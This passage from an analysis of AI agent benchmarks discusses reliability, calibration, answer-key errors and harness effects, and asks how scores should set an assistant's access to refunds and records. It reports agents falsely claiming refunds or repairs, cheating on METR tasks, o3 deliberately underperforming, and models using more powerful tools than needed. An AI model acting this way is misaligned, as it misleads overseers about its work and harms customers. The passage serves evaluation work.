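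The older τ-bench results are still useful because they seem to record something simpler. The outcome scores in Princeton's *Consistency on τ-bench (airline, clean)* are all multiples of 1/26, which suggests that each is the share of the 26 tasks on which all five runs ended the same way. If so, we can use them to put limits on pass^5. The most accurate agent succeeded in 108 of 130 runs (83.1%), and its five runs all ended the same way on 20 tasks. The other six tasks had mixed results and must account for 6 to 24 of the successes, so the agent solved between 17 and 20 tasks every time. The table gives the same calculation for three more agents, and its last column shows what an erratic assistant of equal accuracy would achieve.

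| Accuracy | Tasks on which all five runs ended alike | Tasks solved all five times | Tasks an erratic assistant would solve all five times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 83.1% | 20 of 26 | 17 to 20 | 10 |
| 73.8% | 12 of 26 | 8 to 12 | 6 |
| 65.4% | 8 of 26 | 3 to 8 | 3 |
| 59.2% | 17 of 26 | 9 to 13 | 2 |

Real agents fall between the steady assistant and the erratic one, and some are much steadier than others. The agent with 59.2% accuracy solved more tasks on all five attempts than the one with 65.4%, so a deployer who ranked them by accuracy would pick the less dependable one. The test had only 26 tasks, so the exact counts would probably change in a new test, but the gap between single-attempt accuracy and pass^5 is large for every agent in the table except perhaps the first. Rabanser and colleagues also found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because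 larger models have more ways to approach a task.

The results on confidence give little reason to rely on an assistant to flag its own doubtful cases. On GAIA, calibration scores ranged from 0.38 to 0.97 and had improved in recent models, but the most accurate agent had the worst discrimination, at 0.57, where 0.5 is no better than chance. On τ-bench, every agent was badly overconfident, although newer Claude models were somewhat less so. Rabanser and colleagues also tested the effect of setting aside the answers in which an agent had least confidence. On τ-bench, this did not raise accuracy for most models, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 made even modest gains. With most of these models, a shop that sent only low-confidence refunds to a clerk would be choosing which refunds to check almost at random.

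Rewording requests reduced the agents' performance more than breaking their tools did. On GAIA, robustness to paraphrases ranged from 0.66 to 1.00, while robustness to faults was at least 0.95 for every agent but one. Rewording had less effect on τ-bench, where eight agents scored between 0.84 and 0.98 in Princeton's *Robustness on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a misreading has a limited effect on an airline agent because it has few valid actions to choose from, whereas on the open web a misreading may lead an agent to run a quite different search.

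The high scores for handling faults are less trustworthy. In the published pseudocode, the software around each tool retries a faulty call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of recovery, before the agent receives an error. At those rates, a lasting error reaches the agent in only about 2% of calls. The score also doesn't measure how the agent recovered. In tests by Yang and colleagues, some models switched to a more powerful tool when a narrow one failed briefly. An assistant that did this and still finished the task would count as robust.

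The newest models broke the fewest rules on τ-bench, and most violations were of low or moderate severity. But for every model, the most common violation involved money, such as a wrong charge or refund. GPT-4o judged the violations, so its errors would affect these counts. The researchers also used only one software setup around the models on each benchmark, and another might give different results. Still, the finding about money is directly relevant to the shop's refund tool.

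### Success rates and the length of the task

An assistant's reliability also depends on the length of the task and the success rate the deployer requires. METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, combines these in a measure called the *time horizon*. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR first estimates how long a human expert would take to complete each task. It then fits an S-shaped logistic curve to each agent's results, relating task length to the agent's chance of success. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives the agent a 50% chance of success. Task length is measured in human working time, so the agent may take much more or less time than that.

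On METR's original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a 50% time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% time horizon of 27 minutes. Someone who saw only the first figure might give the agent half a day's work, but requiring an 80% success rate instead of 50% cuts the task length by a factor of nearly eleven. Even then, the agent would fail one time in five, which is far too often for a tool that moves money.

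The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple model of how success falls as tasks get longer, in which an agent is equally likely to fail in every minute of a task. If the agent's 50% horizon is h, its chance of completing a task of length t is 0.5^(t/h). This chance is 0.8 when t = 0.32h, so the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon for any agent. For Opus 4.5, the model predicts an 80% horizon of 93 minutes, more than three times the measured one.

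In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026), Ord gives up the constant-failure-rate model and accepts a reanalysis of METR's data in which the failure rate fell during the task for every AI model. The new formula replaces t/h with (t/h)^k. The failure rate is constant when k is 1, but when k is below 1, an agent that has not yet failed becomes less likely to fail in each further minute. k is mostly about 0.6 for AI agents and about 0.37 for humans.

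METR's logistic curve leads to a similar prediction. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) puts the curve's average slope at roughly 0.6, so the odds of failure multiply by about 1.8 each time task length doubles. On a curve with that slope, the 80% horizon is about a fifth of the 50% horizon.

| How the 80% horizon of Opus 4.5 follows from its 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|
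| Constant failure rate | 93 minutes |
| Logistic curve with METR's average slope | 58 minutes |
| Declining failure rate, k = 0.6 | 44 minutes |
| METR's published figure | 27 minutes |

All three predictions are above 27 minutes. A k of about 0.48 would give that figure, but the reanalysis found that Opus 4.5's k was close to that of other agents. Ord says he is puzzled and suggests that the data for any one model may be too noisy. Whatever the explanation, a deployer can't safely infer an 80% horizon from a 50% one.

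The shop needs reliability far above 80%, where the estimates are much more uncertain. A declining failure rate means that agents do better on very long tasks than Ord's first model implied, but worse on short ones such as refunds. In Ord's comparison, the declining-rate model gives a 99% horizon one-twentieth as long as the logistic curve does, though both fit the data about equally well.

Task length may also be a poor guide to which refunds go wrong. METR excludes a benchmark from its main analysis if doubling the length of a task multiplies the odds of failure by less than 1.28 for more than half the models, because a time horizon then means little. A gift-card refund may take a clerk no longer than any other, but the steady assistant might still get every one wrong. The shop will learn more by testing refunds directly on a copy of its own system. To rule out an error rate of 1% or more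 with 95% confidence, it would need about 300 varied test refunds in a row without a mistake.

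## When a low score shows that access is too broad

Suppose the shop tests its assistant on tickets like those its customers send, and the assistant handles 80% of them correctly. After launch, it will probably get about one ticket in five wrong. Some of these failures will do harm, and how much depends on the assistant's access. A clerk can stop a wrong refund that the assistant has only drafted, but not one it has already paid.

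A low score does not always mean that access is too broad. The test tickets may differ from the real ones, the failures may be harmless, or the assistant may lack the access to turn a mistake into damage. In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) distinguish a failure mode, which is a way a system can fail, from a risk, which also includes the probability of the failure and the severity of its consequences. A benchmark gives an estimate of the probability. Reid and colleagues leave severity out of their analysis because it depends so much on the deployment, so the shop will have to estimate it.

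### The success rate at which broader access pays

Let p be the assistant's success rate and b the benefit of each success. Let h be the share of failures that do harm, and L the average loss from a harmful failure. With broad access, the average value of a task is then

pb − (1 − p)hL

Let d be the net value per task of narrower access, such as letting the assistant write drafts for staff to check. Broader access pays only if its value exceeds d, which happens when

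p > (d + hL) / (b + hL)

The following figures are made up for illustration. Each ticket the assistant resolves alone saves the shop $3. Five percent of its failures do harm, with an average loss of $400, so the average failure costs $20. Drafts are worth $1.50 per ticket after the cost of staff review. The threshold success rate is (1.50 + 20) / (3 + 20), or about 93.5%.

| Per 1,000 tickets (illustrative) | 80% success | 97% success |
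|---|---|---|
| Benefit of successes | $2,400 | $2,910 |
| Harmful failures expected | 10 | 1.5 |
| Loss from harmful failures | $4,000 | $600 |
| Net value with write access | −$1,600 | $2,310 |
| Net value of drafting | $1,500 | $1,500 |
| Write access compared with drafting | $3,100 worse | $810 better |

At 80%, ten bad tickets in a thousand wipe out the gains from the 800 good ones.

An assistant that makes money can also have too much access. With these figures, write access breaks even at a success rate of 87%. An assistant with a 90% success rate earns 70 cents per ticket with write access, but would earn more than twice as much if it only wrote drafts. Rabanser and colleagues similarly write that an agent with 90% success and unpredictable failures may be useful as an assistant yet unacceptable as an autonomous system.

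The threshold depends heavily on the average cost of a failure, hL.

| Share of failures that do harm | Average loss per harmful failure | Success rate needed for write access |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | any | 50% |
| 5% | $40 | 70% |
| 1% | $400 | 78.6% |
| 5% | $400 | 93.5% |
| 25% | $400 | 98.5% |

The row with a $40 loss shows what a limit on refunds could do. If the payment system refused large refunds, so that the average harmful failure cost $40, the 80% assistant would do $500 better per 1,000 tickets with write access than with drafting. Its score would be the same as before, but it would no longer be over-permitted. (The real gain would be smaller, because staff would have to handle the large refunds.)

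The shop can correct a few simplifications in the formula. It assigns no cost to a harmless failure, but a clerk usually has to redo the work. If that costs $2, the threshold rises slightly, to 94.0%. The formula also treats d as fixed, although a better assistant writes better drafts, which makes drafting more valuable too. If staff sometimes approve a wrong draft, the shop should subtract the resulting losses from d.

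The hardest number to measure is h, the share of failures that are harmful. In a test of 100 tickets, the 80% assistant fails about 20 times, and at h = 5% only one of those failures would be harmful on average. More than a third of such tests would show no harmful failures. A shop that then set h to zero would calculate a threshold of 50% and give the assistant the refund tool. But 20 harmless failures are consistent with an h as high as 14%, which would put the threshold at about 97.5%.

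### Losses that an average cannot price

The $400 is an average, which is a reasonable guide to losses that the shop can absorb and earn back. Suppose that on one ticket in a million, the assistant used the customer-records tool in a way that destroyed the business, which is worth $500,000. This would add only 50 cents to the expected loss per ticket, so at 97% success, the formula would still put write access 31 cents per ticket ahead of drafting. With 12,000 tickets a year, the owner would be accepting a 1.2% annual chance of losing the shop for an expected gain of about $3,700 a year. Most owners would sensibly refuse, since a closed shop has no later tickets on which to recover the loss.

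The shop couldn't confirm the one-in-a-million figure anyway. It would need about three million varied tests without such a failure to be 95% confident that the rate was no higher.

Some losses also fall on people the calculation leaves out. If the assistant reveals a customer's new address to a violent former partner, the shop may lose only one account, but no refund will undo the harm to the customer.

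For these losses, the shop should set a hard limit, as Rabanser and colleagues do for safety, and use the formula only for other losses. They cite the US Federal Aviation Administration's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, and an industrial safety standard that requires the probability of a dangerous failure to stay below 1 in 100,000. The shop could not confirm rates this low by testing the assistant on a few hundred tickets. It would have to make the action impossible by removing the delete function, or reversible by keeping backups that the assistant cannot reach.

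### Customer records

Customer relationship management (CRM) software holds a firm's contacts, orders and complaints. Salesforce, which sells CRM software, has published two benchmarks relevant to how much CRM access an assistant should have.

*CRMArena-Pro* (Huang, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2025) tested agents in a real Salesforce system filled with invented data for two companies, one selling to businesses and one to consumers. For each company, it used 100 requests for each of 19 tasks, such as routing a complaint or checking whether a quote breaks company policy. In half of the experiments, the agent received everything in one message. In the other half, a language model played a user who gave details bit by bit, so the agent had to ask for them.

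The best model at the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 58.3% at the consumer company when it had the full request in one message. In conversation its best score was 35.1%, at the company selling to businesses. It was much better at following a fixed workflow, scoring 90.0% at the consumer company, but this fell to 40.0% in conversation. Huang and colleagues read 20 of its failed conversations and found that in nine it never got all the information it needed. The shop's customers also tend to leave things out, so a deployer who had looked only at the 90% would have badly overestimated the assistant.

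We can infer little about refunds from these scores, however, because the agents in CRMArena-Pro could only search and read, so a wrong answer changed no record. A 35% score is a strong reason not to rely on such an agent's answers, but it doesn't measure what share of failures would be harmful if the agent could also change records.

Read access alone can do harm. CRMArena-Pro also tested whether agents would refuse requests for confidential information, including other customers' phone numbers and the company's internal sales figures. In the single-message tests at the company selling to businesses, Gemini 2.5 Pro with ordinary instructions refused one of 240 such requests. With explicit instructions to protect confidential information, it refused 24.2%, but its score on ordinary customer-facing tasks fell from 38.8% to 33.1%. The most cautious model, GPT-4o mini, refused 62.9% with the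 same explicit instructions. An assistant that performed like any of these models would have too much access if it could read every customer's record while talking to the public, even if none of its tools could change anything.

These models are now old. Salesforce's *CRMArena Leaderboard* can't be used to update the figures because it covers only the earlier, simpler CRMArena and lists no models from 2026. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026) provides newer evidence from 555 simulated tasks across nine business domains, in which agents could change records. Each task has its own list of checks, which may cover the tools the agent called and their order, what it told the customer, the final state of the records, and which actions and records were off limits. The agent succeeds only if it passes every check.

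In one example, an agent charged a customer twice for a $15.50 order. Its reply was fine, and it had called the right tools in the right order, but the customer's loyalty balance was 310 points instead of 155. A tester who read only the conversation and didn't check the records would have recorded a success.

The 16 systems in the main comparison succeeded on 64.3% to 83.6% of tasks, and Gemini 3.8 Flash scored highest. If the shop's illustrative figures applied, none would reach the 93.5% needed for write access. Customer support, the domain closest to the shop's work, was by far the hardest. The average system succeeded on 56.4% of support tasks, and the best, Muse Glimmer 30B, succeeded on 68.0%, though it ranked twelfth overall. At 68%, the shop would be $5,860 worse off per 1,000 tickets with write access than with drafting.

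Some results in other domains clear the threshold. The best system passed 63 of 66 tasks in IT service management (95.5%), and another passed all 18 in sales. But these samples are small, and a system with a true success rate of 85% could pass 18 tasks in a row. Picking the best of 16 systems in each domain also biases the top score upward. Such a result could justify a larger test of that one job, but it doesn't yet support unsupervised access.

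Scores on harder business tasks are much lower. EnterpriseOps-Gym, a benchmark from the software company ServiceNow, covers workflows in eight business domains and grades agents by the final state of the databases. Artificial Analysis' *EnterpriseOps-Gym-AA* (2026), which announced an independent version of the test, says that the agent's actions are irreversible and that firms are rushing to deploy agents on live business systems. Artificial Analysis' later results table, *EnterpriseOps-Gym-AA Benchmark*, lists a top success rate of 51.1%, for Claude Fable 5. Both this benchmark and CRM-Agent-Bench check what agents do to records, yet their best scores differ by more than 30 points. The shop can't take its p from either benchmark without first comparing the tasks with its own tickets.

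### IT operations

Site reliability engineers keep online services running. When a service fails, they work out the cause and then repair the service, often under time pressure and with the power to restart or delete almost anything. An assistant that only diagnoses failures needs to read logs and settings, but one that also repairs them needs some of the engineers' power to change live systems.

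*ITBench* (Jha, Arora and colleagues, 2025) contains 102 scenarios based on real IT work. Agents using the best models of the time resolved 11.4% of the reliability scenarios, 25.2% of the compliance and security scenarios, and 25.8% of the cost management scenarios, excluding a separate test of spotting unusual spending. These scores were clear evidence against giving such agents an engineer's permissions in 2025.

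Later scores are much higher, but they measure something narrower. *ITBench-AA* (Artificial Analysis and IBM, 2026) has an agent attempt 59 reliability tasks three times each. The agent receives recorded alerts, logs and settings from a failure in Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines, and must list the components that caused the failure. In one task, customers could not reach a website because a network rule was blocking all its traffic, and the correct answer was the name of that rule.

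An agent that misses any of the true causes scores zero for the attempt. If it finds them all, its score is the fraction of the causes it listed that are correct. For example, an agent that names both true causes of a failure and two components that didn't cause it scores 0.5. Claude Opus 4.7 led with 47% when the benchmark appeared in May 2026. *ITBench-AA Benchmark*, a later set of results from Artificial Analysis, lists GPT-5.6 Sol first with 56.2% and Step 5 Preview second with 55.6%.

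A deployer shouldn't use the 56.2% as p in the formula, because it is not a success rate. GPT-5.6 Sol must have found all the true causes in at least 56.2% of its attempts, and perhaps in many more where it also listed components that weren't at fault. How much these extra names matter depends on the assistant's access. An engineer who reads the list loses a few minutes on each one, but an assistant with permission to restart whatever it names could interrupt a healthy service each time. The useful figure is how often the list contains every true cause if the assistant only gives advice, and how often it contains every true cause and nothing else if the assistant makes repairs.

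Longer investigations tended to produce more false suspects. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview took 83 steps per task on average and scored 30%, while GPT-5.5 took 31 steps and scored 46%. Giving an assistant more time may not make it safer.

*SREGym* (2026), a benchmark that runs live systems, reports that many commercial and open-source agents for this work are already available and that research extends from diagnosis to repair. It also notes that recorded data cannot test repairs, because the agent has no live system to repair. The survey *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026) concludes more generally that the choice of benchmark limits what a developer can claim about an agent.

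For a buyer considering a product that repairs systems, a low ITBench-AA score is evidence against giving the agent repair access, because an agent that blames the wrong component is likely to repair the wrong one. A high score wouldn't be evidence for repair access, though, because a correct diagnosis doesn't show that the agent can carry out the repair without breaking something.

### Computer use

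Some assistants operate ordinary programs through the screen, mouse and keyboard. When a user lets such an assistant work on a logged-in computer, it gets all of the account's permissions, and there may be no list of tools the user can shorten to limit its access. In June 2026, the best assistant on OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of computer use, fully completed 20.6% of the tasks.

At that rate, about four attempts in five fail. Using the assistant unsupervised would be better than not using it only if the average failure cost less than about 26% of what a success earns. Filling in a spare copy of a spreadsheet might meet this condition, but paying bills from a company account would not. The figure predates GPT-6 Astra, so it is better evidence about deployments of that summer than about later ones.

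p should measure full completion, but many benchmarks report more generous scores. AutomationBench-AA, for example, tests agents on business workflows in simulated web applications and scores the share of each task's objectives that the agent meets without violating a guardrail. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports 69% for GPT-6 Astra, up from 60% for GPT-5.6 Sol. An agent could score 69% by finishing 69% of the tasks, or by meeting about two-thirds of the objectives in every task and completing none. With write access, an agent that leaves every task partly done might do more harm than one that never started. If the shop's assistant cancels an order but doesn't refund it, the customer is worse off than before.

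### Assistants that fail by doing nothing

A failed task often leaves everything as it was, and when failures are harmless, a low score doesn't necessarily mean that access is too broad. With h at zero, the threshold for the shop's assistant drops to d/b, or 50%. An assistant that resolves 60% of tickets and hands the rest to a clerk untouched earns $1.80 per ticket with write access, against $1.50 for drafting. An assistant that succeeds 99% of the time but loses $400 at each failure is much worse, because it costs the shop about a dollar per ticket.

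Real assistants' failures seem to be more mixed. On CRM-Agent-Bench tasks that explicitly forbid certain actions or changes, Banerjee and colleagues found that systems failed at least one check in 33.2% of trials and broke a prohibition in 8.8%, so about a quarter of the failures involved something forbidden.

That quarter is only a rough guide to h. It may be too high, because the benchmark counts a forbidden attempt even if the tool rejects it, and some tasks are designed to tempt the agent to break a rule. It may also be too low, because an agent can do harm without breaking an explicit prohibition, as in the double charge. Still, a quarter is five times the share assumed for the shop, and at h = 25% the threshold for write access would be 98.5%.

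An assistant that does nothing can still cause harm if it reports that it has done the job. Banerjee and colleagues give the example of an agent that tells a customer it has issued a refund but never calls the refund tool. The customer stops asking, and the shop finds out when the customer complains to the bank. Across four systems, they found that checking only the agent's reply overstated success by 10.5 to 11 percentage points compared with the full checks, so on roughly one task in ten the reply was satisfactory but something else was wrong.

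A similar problem arises in IT operations. Researchers at IBM and UC Berkeley classified the failures in 310 records of an agent attempting ITBench's reliability tasks, and their categories include giving up too soon and wrongly confirming success. Giving up leaves the outage unresolved, but a false report of a repair may also lead engineers to stop working on it while the service is still down.

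The shop can test the objection on its own assistant by reading the failed tickets and recording what the assistant changed and what it told the customer in each. A failure is harmless only if the assistant changed nothing and clearly told the customer that the work wasn't done. Harmless failures are a reason to leave the access as it is, though the shop may still want a better assistant.

### Whether ability should ever justify access

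A security engineer might reject the whole calculation and argue that the shop should assume somebody will eventually trick the assistant or take it over. The shop would then give the assistant only the access it could tolerate an attacker having, however well the assistant handles honest customers.

The engineer is right about tools that the job doesn't require, which least privilege rules out regardless of the assistant's score. A high success rate on ordinary tickets is not evidence that the assistant can resist attacks.

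The refund tool is a harder case because the job does require it. If the shop granted access based on need alone, it would give the tool to both the 80% assistant and the 97% assistant, although the first would lose it $1,600 per 1,000 tickets and the second would earn it $2,310. If the shop instead granted only the access it could tolerate an attacker having, it might refuse the tool to both and forgo the additional $810 that the better assistant would earn compared with drafting.

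The formula can take account of attacks. Let a be the average loss to attackers per ticket when the assistant has broad access, and assume that staff would catch the same attacks in a draft. The threshold becomes

p > (d + a + hL) / (b + hL)

If successful attacks cost the shop an average of 50 cents per ticket, the required success rate rises from 93.5% to 95.7%. At $1.50 per ticket, the difference between b and d, the required rate reaches 100%, and even a perfect assistant would do no better with write access than with drafting. Three $500 thefts per 1,000 tickets would cost that much. For the 97% assistant, two would be enough to make drafting the better choice.

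## When the score itself misleads

The success rate p in the shop's formula comes from a test, and tests contain mistakes. The shop will restrict an assistant that could have done the work if the measured rate is too low, and will hand over tools that the assistant can't be trusted with if the rate is too high.

Suppose a share q of the test tickets have wrong answer keys, so that even a perfect assistant fails them, and a share z have such loose checks that any assistant passes. If the assistant succeeds at rate p on the sound tickets, its measured score m is (1 − q − z)p + z. Rearranging gives

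p = (m − z) / (1 − q − z)

With the shop's illustrative figures, a measured score of 80% could mean any of the following.

| Faults in the test | Success rate on sound tickets | Write access compared with drafting, per 1,000 tickets |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | $3,100 worse |
| 15% of tickets impossible to pass | 94.1% | About $150 better |
| 15% of tickets impossible to fail | 76.5% | About $3,900 worse |
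| 15% of each | 92.9% | About $140 worse |

Equal numbers of impossible tickets and free passes tend to lower a good assistant's score. Each impossible ticket takes away a success the assistant would almost certainly have had, while each free pass adds very little.

### Faulty tasks and unclear rules

Rabanser and colleagues left out 24 of the 50 τ-bench airline tasks, in which researchers at Amazon had found errors. Accuracy was much higher on the other 26 tasks than on the full 50, and predictability and safety improved for almost every agent. Calibration improved most, since an agent that is confident of a correct answer looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong. Consistency and robustness did not reliably improve, so the faulty tasks don't account for the agents' inconsistency.

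In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) checked the same 50 tasks and found errors in 25. Nine had answer keys that conflicted with the airline's policy, eight gave the simulated customer ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. Without these tasks, the average pass^5 of 13 models rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. The two averages imply that the models completed only about 1.6% of the faulty tasks on all five attempts. A deployer who relied on the original figure would have underestimated these models by about half.

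Some of that rise may come from how the researchers looked for errors. They began with tasks that nearly every agent failed, so a fair but very hard task was more likely to attract suspicion than an easy one with a lenient check. They then reviewed the tasks by hand, but careful reviewers disagree about which tasks are faulty. Kirgis and colleagues reached the same verdict as the Amazon team on only 41 of the 50 tasks, and they found faults in five of the 26 that Rabanser and colleagues had treated as clean.

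An audit that starts from failures will also tend to miss tasks that are too easy to pass. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that an agent that does nothing scores 38% on the τ-bench airline tasks and 6% on the retail ones. It passes tasks where the right outcome is to leave the database unchanged. Repeating the test doesn't help, because the agent does nothing every time and pass^k stays at 38% for every k. An agent that outputs all the data scores 40% on the airline tasks, though at the shop that would be a serious leak of customer records. The tasks that require no change do have some use, since an assistant that is too eager to pay refunds will fail them, but the score doesn't distinguish a correct refusal from a crash.

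OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes similar trouble in a well-known coding test. SWE-bench gives a model a problem from an open-source software project and runs hidden tests on the code it writes. In 2024, engineers reviewed 1,699 of its problems, with three experts reviewing each one, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI later re-examined 138 of the 500 that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and found that at least 59.4% of those 138 were flawed. In one, the hidden tests required a function name that the problem description never mentioned, so a working solution that used any other name failed.

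The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI examined, which were ones its model found difficult, and not to the whole benchmark. That is 82 problems, about 16% of the 500. If none of them could be solved from the information given, a perfect programmer would score about 84%, not far above the best result at the time, 80.9%.

OpenAI recommended another test, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement, then audited it too and withdrew the recommendation. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the test's 731 public tasks are broken. A review by AI agents under human supervision found 200 broken tasks, and a separate review by engineers found 249. Some of the hidden tests were again too strict, but others checked so little that an incomplete fix could pass. This second fault was the one the engineers named most often in 9.4% of the tasks, compared with 4.1% in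 the agent review. The best pass rate was 80.3%, so if 30% of the tasks are broken, that model must have passed at least about a third of the broken ones. Some broken tasks therefore lower the score and others raise it, and a deployer can't tell from the total which error is larger.

An answer key can also be "wrong" because the rules have more than one reasonable reading. Cao (2026), in *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, studied τ²-bench, a later version of τ-bench. Its airline policy lets customers with basic economy tickets upgrade their cabin, and lets customers with other tickets change their flights. It doesn't specify whether a basic economy customer may upgrade in order to change the flight. Some agents allowed this and others refused, but the key for each task accepted only one answer. Such gaps affected seven of the 50 airline tasks. Excluding those tasks raised GPT-5's score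 from 60.0% to 64.5%, but raised the scores of the other two models tested by less than a percentage point.

A deployer may do better to rewrite an ambiguous rule, or have the software enforce it, than to drop the tasks it affects. If the shop's own returns policy is unclear, its assistant will probably treat real customers inconsistently too. Cao also found two ambiguities in the retail policy, but they affected no tasks because the retail tools blocked the disputed actions. The next version, τ³-bench, revised 29 of the 50 airline tasks without changing the policy, and gave opposite answers to two tasks that depend on the same unclear rule.

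### Problems the model has seen before

A language model learns from a lot of public text, which may include the test. To check for this, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about the problems in SWE-bench Verified. All three could reproduce the original human-written fix, or exact details of the problem, for at least some tasks. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of these, the tests required a setting that the description did not mention, and the model's reasoning included information about the software's later release notes.

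OpenAI doesn't quantify how much this raised the scores. But when a model remembers a published fix, that is little evidence of how it would handle a fault nobody has fixed yet, which is the work a deployer wants done.

The agent may also be able to find the answer during the test. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories. The shop could easily make this mistake by testing the assistant on last month's tickets in a copy of today's system, where the order records show which refunds the clerks paid. For each ticket, it should restore the copy to the system's state before that ticket arrived.

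### The software around the model

The model under test runs inside a *harness*, software that gives the model information, carries out its actions and controls how much of its earlier work it can see. Changing the harness can affect the score more than changing the model.

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games with no instructions, so the player has to work out both the rules and the goal. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, which runs the test, reports the model's scores with two harnesses. Astra's best score was 62.7% with the Standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. Its best score was 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves the model's reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. Even with its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% with the second harness.

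OpenAI had reported a similar effect for its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when the harness kept the model's reasoning and condensed old material instead of discarding it. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra suggest a similar effect.

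Both of Astra's scores are valid, but they measure different things. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies on equal terms, and the other harness to measure what a model can do with its maker's own features. A deployer should check which harness more closely resembles the software it will run. If the shop's system drops the start of a long conversation, a score from a harness that preserves everything will be too high for it. If the system preserves everything, relying on a score from a harness that drops the start would lead the shop to restrict the assistant needlessly.

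Comparing scores across harnesses is even more misleading. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, set Astra's 99.9% beside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's figure came from the Standard harness. On that harness, Astra scored 62.7%, still far above Sol's score.

Smaller faults in the set-up usually make scores too low. Kirgis and colleagues cite a cybersecurity test in which installing missing software packages raised performance by 10%. In another test they describe, the instructions were to abstain when unsure, but the harness's built-in instructions encouraged the agent to supply as much as possible, which reduced its accuracy. If the shop's prompt includes instructions both to "always resolve the customer's problem" and to hand doubtful cases to a clerk, a poor score may reflect the prompt more than the model.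 Rewriting the prompt is less disruptive than withdrawing the refund tool.

### Cheating

An agent can also pass a test by cheating, which METR (2026) defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using strategies that the task forbids, instead of solving the task as intended. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested on the same harness. The estimate of the model's 50% time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR treated the cheating attempts.

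| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement. Counting the attempts as failures may understate the model's ability, because it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting them as successes credits it with work it did not do. Leaving them out removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. METR instead relied on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend in AI capabilities, and concluded that the model was not far ahead of competing models.

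Deciding how to score an attempt that breaks the test's rules is easier for a deployer than for METR, because the deployer wants to know how the assistant will behave, not how capable it might be at its best. Such an attempt should count as a failure in p. The shop should also record it as a broken rule, since the assistant might do something similar with a customer's order. METR thinks the prompts and the exact wording of a task can influence how often a model cheats, so the rate in the shop's own set-up may differ.

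Some models have instead failed on purpose. Kirgis and colleagues cite tests in which OpenAI's o3 deliberately gave wrong answers to science questions after reasoning that a good score would count against it. The resulting score understates the model's ability, and evaluators are likely to discover this only by reading the agent's records.

### Scores that are out of date

On ARC-AGI-3's Standard harness, GPT-5.5 scored 0.4%, GPT-5.6 Sol 7.8% and GPT-6 Astra 62.7%. According to OpenAI, the best pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Faults in that test make both figures doubtful, but they can't easily explain the whole increase. A shop that restricted its assistant because of last year's score, and has since moved to a newer model, may be restricting it for a weakness the new model doesn't have.

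An old score can also be too high. The shop might switch to a cheaper model, or replace its order system with one that labels refunds differently. Rabanser and colleagues recommend repeating tests regularly, because an agent's reliability can decline unnoticed as the databases and interfaces around it change.

### Whether the test resembles the job

Even a test with no errors may measure the wrong thing. A test is *valid* to the extent that it measures what it claims to measure and its results match what happens in real use. Kirgis and colleagues separate internal validity, whether the score reflects the agent's ability, from external validity, whether that ability carries over to the real setting. The shop should compare the test with the deployment's tools, data and unusual cases to judge external validity.

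A test that offers only the order lookup and the refund tool can't show whether the assistant would use the customer-records tool available in the live system. A small test database can also mislead. If one customer in a test database of 400 has a given surname, about a hundred of the shop's 40,000 customers would share it, and the assistant would have to pick the right one.

Rare cases are easy to leave out by accident. If one ticket in 500 involves an order that two customers paid for jointly, a random sample of 300 tickets has a 55% chance of containing none. More common cases can go missing when somebody picks the test tickets by hand. Suppose the assistant handles 98% of ordinary refunds correctly but only 40% of gift-card refunds, which make up a tenth of the total. A test without gift cards would give a success rate of 98%, above the shop's 93.5% threshold for write access. The real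 rate is 0.9 × 98% + 0.1 × 40%, or 92.2%, which is below the threshold.

Simulated customers are often more reasonable than real ones. Kirgis and colleagues took 13 τ-bench tasks in which the customer presses for something the policy forbids, and had a language model count how often each agent gave in. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had about the same reliability score (pass^5), but GPT-4 Turbo was roughly four times as likely to be talked into an improper refund, credit or upgrade. The sample is small and both models are old, but a shop that compared only their reliability scores would not have seen this difference. *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026) builds customers' emotions, which ordinary tests also tend to omit, into 580 tasks across ten domains.

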